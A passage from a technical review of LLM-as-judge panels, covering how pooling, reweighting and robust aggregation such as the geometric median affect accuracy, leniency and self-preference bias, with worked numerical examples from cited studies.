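These gains are small, and they are probably somewhat inflated because Li, Yu and Li chose and scored the panels on the same items. An improvement of 0.1 points is one item in 1,000. The search also requires human labels, and anyone who has them can find the best single judge too. Choosing judges by developer was again a weak substitute. Limiting nine-judge panels to one model per family raised median diversity by about 2% on two sets and not at all on the third.

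*Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) describes a more flexible method that predicts each judge's reliability on a given item and picks the jury accordingly. In one task, it chose three judges from a pool of ten for each item. These juries tended to fail on items where even the top three judges had low predicted reliability, so better selection can't help when the pool has no suitable judge.

### Other comparisons with the best member

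*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) used nine sets of human-graded examples to compare judges that check answers against a list of criteria. The judges were ordinary language models and two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. No jury that took the median of its members' verdicts was clearly more accurate than its best member.

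Despite their different design, the two decision models tended to make the same mistakes as the ordinary judges. On the errors Jev made with most confidence, the ordinary judges gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% if their errors had been independent. For Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

A majority vote of models did about as well as the best single judge on a question of taste. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked people and eight leading models to compare positions for an advertisement inside a chatbot's reply. The models' majority vote matched the human choice 47.87% of the time when the advertisement carried a label and 50.43% when it did not. The best single judges scored 48.14% and 50.32%, but a different model was best each time. The vote beat the average judge by 1.4 and 1.8 points, and using it did not require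 knowing which judge was best.

Ai and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on human choices. It scored 50.54% and 55.76%, higher than all the others, so training on human data improved the judging more than adding seven judges did.

*GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public-law exams, cites a study of exam scripts that found a large gain from pooling three models. The pool agreed with expert marks better than its best member did, by up to 0.15 in weighted kappa, with the largest gain when the judges had the full grading context. Pooling may help more with marks on a scale, where a harsh judge and a generous one can offset each other.

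### Reweighting the votes

If some judges are better than others or share a bias, equal votes waste information. Kohli tested several weighting methods and measured how much each one closed the gap between the real panel and the simulated independent one. Dawid–Skene, a standard method, estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of votes, without human labels. It closed 10.5% of the gap on AlphaNLI but lowered accuracy on MNLI from 72.0% to 70.7%. Weighting judges by their known accuracy added 0.2 points on MNLI and nothing on the other tests.

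A third method gave less weight to judges with overlapping errors. It closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench but cut accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%. Kohli leaves out this unstable method and concludes that reweighting closes at most 11% of the gap.

Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, take a different approach and try to model the shared bias itself. They assume that hidden factors drive the judges' scores: the true quality of an answer, plus confounders such as its length or style. For numerical scores, the method works in these steps:

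1. Calculate how each pair of judges' scores move together once the other judges' scores are taken into account.
2. Split that pattern into direct links between particular judges and a few hidden factors that affect many judges.
3. Treat the factor behind the most shared variation as quality.
4. Weight each judge by how strongly its scores follow that factor.

Across 12 benchmarks, CARE reduced error by up to 26.8%. The main risk is in its third step, where the method will mistake length for quality if every judge rewards length more strongly than quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings when this seems likely. The method also suits large panels better than small ones, since three judges have only three pairwise correlations, too few to separate quality from a second factor. Kohli argues that CARE must have the same limit as the other methods, but did not test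 it.

Qian, Sun and colleagues (*Who can we trust?*, ICML 2026) infer each judge's reliability from pairwise comparisons alone. They extend the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every answer a strength and predicts the winner of a pair from the difference in strengths. Their version adds a number for each judge that reflects how closely its verdicts follow those strengths. The method consistently beat plain averaging.

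The reliability scores correlated strongly with logical consistency. A consistent judge that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. But a judge that always prefers the longer answer is perfectly consistent, so without human labels, Qian and colleagues' method can find erratic judges more easily than a bias that all the judges share.

### Correcting shared leniency

One such bias is leniency. In *Beyond Consensus*, a National University of Singapore study summarised in AICET's *Mitigating the Agreeableness Bias in LLM Judge Evaluations*, 14 models judged one another's feedback on 366 faulty Python programs written by high-school students. The judges recognised valid feedback more than 96% of the time but caught invalid feedback less than 25% of the time.

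Condorcet's theorem implies that majority voting makes a panel worse than a single judge here, because each judge misses most bad answers. If three independent judges each catch 25% of bad answers, their majority catches only 15.6%. In the study, majority voting reduced the largest error in estimating a model's quality only from 17.6% to 14.8%. Rejecting feedback whenever at least 4 of the 14 judges objected reduced it to 2.8%. The right threshold depends on how lenient the judges are, so it would have to be set separately for a new panel.

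Calibration with human labels reduced the largest error further, to 1.2%. The idea is to measure how often judges accept good and bad answers, then work backwards from the share they accept. Suppose a judge accepts 96% of valid answers and 75% of invalid ones. If 80% of a model's answers are valid, the judge will accept 0.8 × 0.96 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 91.8% of them. Someone who knows both acceptance rates can recover the true figure:

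(0.918 − 0.75) / (0.96 − 0.75) = 0.80

Such a correction is sensitive to small errors. With these rates, a one-point error in the share of answers accepted shifts the estimate by almost five points. AICET used human labels for feedback from five models, and the labeling took about 200 hours. The correction also adjusts only a model's overall score, so it can't identify which accepted answers are wrong.

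## Does pooling remove self-preference and the damage done by a faulty judge?

Pooling usually weakens self-preference but does not remove it, and a panel can still disadvantage a model from a different family than every judge. A faulty judge does limited damage as long as its scores stay within the scoring scale. Using the median score instead of the mean often limits the damage further.

### How much of a bias survives

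Suppose a panel averages the scores of three judges, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere, and each judge adds 0.6 points to answers from its own family. The boosts cancel out in comparisons among the three families, but a Mistral model scores 0.2 points lower than an equally good model from any of them. The boosts may also differ in size. If the OpenAI judge adds 0.9 points and the Cohere judge adds nothing, OpenAI's models gain a 0.3-point advantage over Cohere's.

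In a majority vote of three, a biased judge decides the result only when the other two disagree. Suppose it picks its own model family's answer 90% of the time when two answers are equally good, while the other two judges pick at random. The panel then picks that answer 70% of the time. The gap between the two answers' win rates shrinks from 80 points to 40, so half the bias remains, compared with a third under averaging.

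### Self-preference on criteria that a program can check

A judge that gives its own answers high scores may be biased, or its answers may be better. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, distinguished these cases by using criteria that a program can check. They used IFEval, which contains instructions such as "no commas", and LiveCodeBench, where software tests show whether a model's code works. Twelve models completed the tasks and then judged all the answers, one criterion at a time.

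Pombal and colleagues looked at the criteria that an answer had failed, and counted how often each judge passed them anyway:

self-preference ratio = (share of its own failures that a judge passes) / (average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes)

If a judge passes 12% of its own failed outputs and 8% of those from unrelated models, its ratio is 1.5. A ratio of 1 means the judge shows no self-preference, though it may still be equally lenient to all models.

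They then took a majority vote of five judges from different families and calculated the panel's ratio for each member's answers:

| Member | LiveCodeBench, alone | LiveCodeBench, panel | IFEval, alone | IFEval, panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 4.18 | 1.47 | 1.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 0.48 | 1.12 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 0.41 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
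| Qwen 3 235B | 0.83 | 0.95 | 1.30 | 1.19 |

The vote cut GPT-5's ratio on LiveCodeBench by almost four-fifths, but the panel was still about four times as likely to pass GPT-5's failures as those of unrelated models. On IFEval, none of the changes was statistically significant.

Pombal and colleagues count four significant reductions on LiveCodeBench, but only those for GPT-5 and Claude brought the ratio closer to 1. Gemma's ratio fell from 1.03, which is almost unbiased, to 0.41. Pooling therefore created a new imbalance, with the panel less than half as likely to pass Gemma's failures as those of unrelated models.

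GPT-5's own vote can't fully explain the remaining 4.18, because it is one of five and the panel passes a failed test only if at least two other judges also pass it. One possible reason is that a strong model's failures are harder to spot. Pombal and colleagues checked this for GPT-5 as a single judge by grouping answers by how hard they were to judge. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups and was 0 in the easiest, so difficulty explains only part of the bias. The panel's 4.18 is not corrected for difficulty. Shared errors also contribute, since the five judges agreed more often than chance even on tests that every model had failed.

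A judge can have a ratio of 20 and still make few errors. GPT-5 was the most accurate judge on LiveCodeBench, with 97% of its verdicts correct.

### Do accurate judges make a panel less biased?

Pombal and colleagues conclude that including high-quality judges reduces self-preference the most, and that mixing model families helps less. The regression in their appendix does not support this. It covers all 2,497 possible panels of two to six judges, but it predicts the average of the members' individual ratios before any vote, so it can't show how much bias the vote removed.

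The coefficient on accuracy is also positive. On LiveCodeBench it is 17.6, so when a panel's members were 10 percentage points more accurate on average, their individual ratios averaged about 1.8 higher. GPT-5 probably accounts for much of this, because it is both the most accurate judge and by far the most biased. The coefficient on the number of families is tiny on IFEval and not significant on LiveCodeBench.

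Using a panel as the reference can also hide its members' bias. HealthBench, a test of medical chat, has no program to check answers, so Pombal and colleagues used a majority vote across five model families as the reference. Against this reference, GPT-5 scored itself 4.6 points too high on a 100-point scale, after they adjusted for its general strictness. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b looked unbiased, with a self-preference ratio of 1.00. When they rebuilt the reference without the judge's own family, gpt-oss-120b's ratio rose to about 1.3.

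### Weak judges can dilute a strong judge's bias

A panel reduced self-preference much more clearly in a study of hiring. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) asked language models to write new summaries for 2,245 human-written résumés. Each model then chose between its own summary and the human one. After controls for writing quality, GPT-4o's bias was 82%, which means choosing its own summary about 91% of the time and the human one 9%.

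Xu and colleagues then added two small models that showed little self-preference, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, and took a majority vote. GPT-4o's bias fell to 30%, and DeepSeek-V3's fell from 72% to 29%. Llama 3.3 70B's bias fell from 79% to 23% even though its whole panel came from one family, so mixing families wasn't necessary to reduce bias in this case.

However, a panel can remove much of this bias without judging well. If the two small models had picked summaries at random, the vote would still have halved GPT-4o's bias, to 41%. So the drop to 30% is not evidence that the panel chose better résumés.

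A panel of large models might also do less to protect human writers. GPT-4o chose DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own more often than not, so its preference for its own text over human text may partly be a preference for machine-written prose. Voting will not remove that preference if the other judges share it.

### Preference for a judge's relatives

Self-preference can extend to other models in the same family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured this with open models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families. Judges from all four families compared pairs of answers to 194 prompts, in both orders, making 9,312 judgments. No judge evaluated its own answers.

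The obvious method is to compare a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others. But this confuses bias with quality. Qwen's answers were the strongest, so the Qwen judge looked heavily biased (+16.0 points), while the Yi judge looked neutral (−0.4) because Yi's answers were the weakest. Awuni and colleagues instead held the answers fixed and compared the judges. For example, they compared the Yi judge's support for Yi's answers with the other judges' support for the same answers:

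| Family | Extra support from its own judge |
|---|---|
| Gemma | 8.4 points |
| Qwen | 7.6 points |
| Yi | 7.6 points |
| Llama | 3.4 points |

The average bias was 6.7 points. In a panel of three with one related judge, averaging would reduce a bias of this size to about 2 points. That is still larger than the median gap of 1.09 points that Awuni and colleagues found between neighbouring models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0.

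Familiarity may explain part of the preference. Text from a judge's own family was easier for it to predict, with each token about twice as probable on average. Adding predictability to the statistical model reduced the family effect by 61%, though this doesn't prove that predictability causes the bias.

These estimates may also be too low. In 55.4% of comparisons, the judge changed its choice when the order of the answers changed. Awuni and colleagues counted these cases as ties, which removes the effect of position but also any family preference in them.

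The choice of panel also affected the results. Panels in which one judge was related to one of the two candidates gave a different result from a balanced panel of all four families in 18.5% of comparisons. Not all of these changes come from favouritism, because any change of members alters some verdicts. Removing one family from the balanced panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of results.

### General leniency is a different bias

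A judge may also be too generous or too harsh to everyone. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, asked ten models to rate sentences for sentiment and toxicity, and compared their average ratings with people's. Groups of three different models reduced the average deviation by 37.0% for sentiment and 34.6% for toxicity. If the judges' biases had been independent and centred on zero, averaging three would have reduced it by about 42%, so the groups achieved most of that reduction. The absolute gains were small, about 0.03 and 0.06 points on a seven-point scale.

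These figures do not measure self-preference, because the judges were not choosing between their own text and other models'. In a separate test, Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that Gemini 3.7 Flash was unusually lenient when it graded answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, and they suggest that this may be related to self-preference. But every answer in that test came from the same model, so Gemini 3.7 Flash may be lenient in general.

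### Excluding related judges

A panel can avoid self-preference by barring each judge from grading models made by its own developer. *CoEval* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) applies this rule in a system that writes its own test questions, collects answers and scores them.

The rule can leave a panel with few good judges. One of CoEval's panels consisted of GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Qwen2.5-1.5B and SmolLM2-1.7B, and the first two were also among the three models under test. Applying the rule to those two models would leave only the two tiny judges to grade them.

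Exclusion also means that different models are graded by different judges. Suppose the OpenAI judge gives every answer a 4, and the Anthropic and Google judges give every answer a 3. A Mistral model gets the average of all three, 3.33, while an equally good OpenAI model is graded only by the other two and gets 3. Subtracting each judge's usual leniency before averaging would remove this error. Another solution is to choose judges from developers with no model in the comparison, so that the same panel can grade every model. This is difficult when the comparison includes models from all the leading developers.

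Pombal and colleagues note that models from different companies may also be related through similar training data or distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. A rule based on company names would miss these links.

CoEval also gives less weight to judges that disagree with the rest of the panel. Apartsin and Aperstein report that this gives zero weight to a judge that answers at random or always gives the same score. The method needs no human labels, but it relies on most of the panel being sound.

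### When a judge fails

Judges can also fail outright. Suppose two judges score an answer 4, but the third's reply is malformed and the program records a 0. The mean is 2.67 and the median is 4.

*ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) measured the rate of such parsing failures on two datasets of human-rated answers. The average was 0.59% on HelpSteer 2 and 3.38% on HelpSteer 3, but one small model, Gemma-4B, failed on 33% of HelpSteer 3. If failures are independent, a panel of three judges with the average rates would have at least one failure on 1.8% of HelpSteer 2 items and 9.8% of HelpSteer 3 items.

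Parsing failures are simple to handle because the program can detect an unreadable score and then query the judge again or average the other two scores. A robust voting function is more useful when the faulty scores look real, such as when a judge gives everything top marks.

### The geometric median

RoPoLL, short for Robust Panel of LLM Judges, replaces the mean with the geometric median. This is useful when each judge gives several scores, for example for helpfulness and clarity. Each judge's scores form a point in space, and the geometric median is the point z with the smallest total distance to all N of them:

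z = argmin Σ ‖z − yᵢ‖

Here yᵢ is judge i's set of scores. The calculation starts from the mean, weights each judge by one divided by its distance from the current estimate, and takes a new weighted average. It repeats the weighting and averaging until the estimate stops changing, so a judge far from the others ends up with little weight. If each judge gives only one score, the result is the ordinary median.

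Suppose two working judges give (3, 3) and (2, 2) on a scale from 0 to 5, and a faulty one gives (0, 5). The working judges average (2.5, 2.5). The three methods give:

| Method | Result | Distance from (2.5, 2.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (1.67, 3.33) | 1.18 |
| Separate median for each score | (2, 3) | 0.71 |
| Geometric median | (2.21, 2.79) | 0.41 |

With three judges, the geometric median can withstand one arbitrary fault but not two.

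### Tests with artificial faults

Acharya and colleagues corrupted some of the scores from panels of three open models and measured the error against reference scores. In one test on HelpSteer 2, they replaced 30% of the judges' score sets with random mixtures of the lowest and highest marks. Combining the panel's scores with the geometric median gave an error of 1.18, while taking the mean gave about 1.45. Mistral Large 3, a much larger judge, had an error of 1.55 when the same share of its scores was corrupted.

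A rate of 30% is about 50 times the natural failure rate on HelpSteer 2. The type of fault also matters. When Acharya and colleagues replaced scores with zeros, as a parsing failure does, the two methods differed by no more than 0.3 points in either direction.

A calculation shows why the median may not help there. Suppose the right score is 4, and each of three judges returns a 4 unless it fails and returns a 0. At a 30% failure rate, at least two judges fail on 21.6% of items. The median is then 0, while the mean stays above 0 if one judge works. The root-mean-square error, which penalises large misses heavily, is 1.86 for the median and 1.60 for the mean. The median has the lower error only when judges fail less than one time in six. Natural failure rates are usually well below that, so the median would be the better choice if the program recorded failures as zeros.

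The geometric median is almost as accurate as the mean when no scores are corrupted. Its error was typically 0.9% higher than the mean's, and at most 6.4% higher. The mean was also slightly better when the added errors were random noise around the right score.

### Is the mean's bias really unbounded?

Acharya and colleagues prove that a faulty judge can bias the mean without limit, however many judges the panel has. But their proof relies on the faulty judge's score moving further from the truth as the panel grows, which requires scores outside the scale. They also note that the program reading the scores keeps them on the scale.

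On a scale from 0 to K, one faulty judge among N can move the mean by at most K/N. On a scale from 0 to 4, that limit is 1.33 points for three judges and 0.8 for five. If every judge has the same failure rate, a larger panel doesn't help, but the average bias is at most that rate times K. At HelpSteer 2's natural failure rate, this limit is about 0.02 points.

The paper's most dramatic result has the same weakness. In one test, on a scale that ends at 4, the mean's error reached about 4,951, compared with 9.2 for the geometric median. A program that rejected impossible scores would have prevented both errors.

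The proof also does not apply to the 2024 panel's verdicts on factual questions. Acharya and colleagues describe that panel as using a mean, but it combined those verdicts by majority vote, which is the same as taking the median when each verdict is 0 or 1.

A faulty judge can still damage a majority vote. Suppose one of three judges always answers "True", and the other two are each right 80% of the time and err independently. The panel rejects a wrong answer only if both working judges reject it, so it catches 64% of wrong answers. If the third judge worked as well as the other two and also erred independently, the panel would catch 89.6%.

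The median offers less protection against self-preference, because a biased score may be close to the other scores. Suppose two judges unrelated to the model that wrote an answer score it 3 and 4, and a related judge scores it 5 when a fair score would be 3. The bias raises the mean from 3.33 to 4 and the median from 3 to 4.
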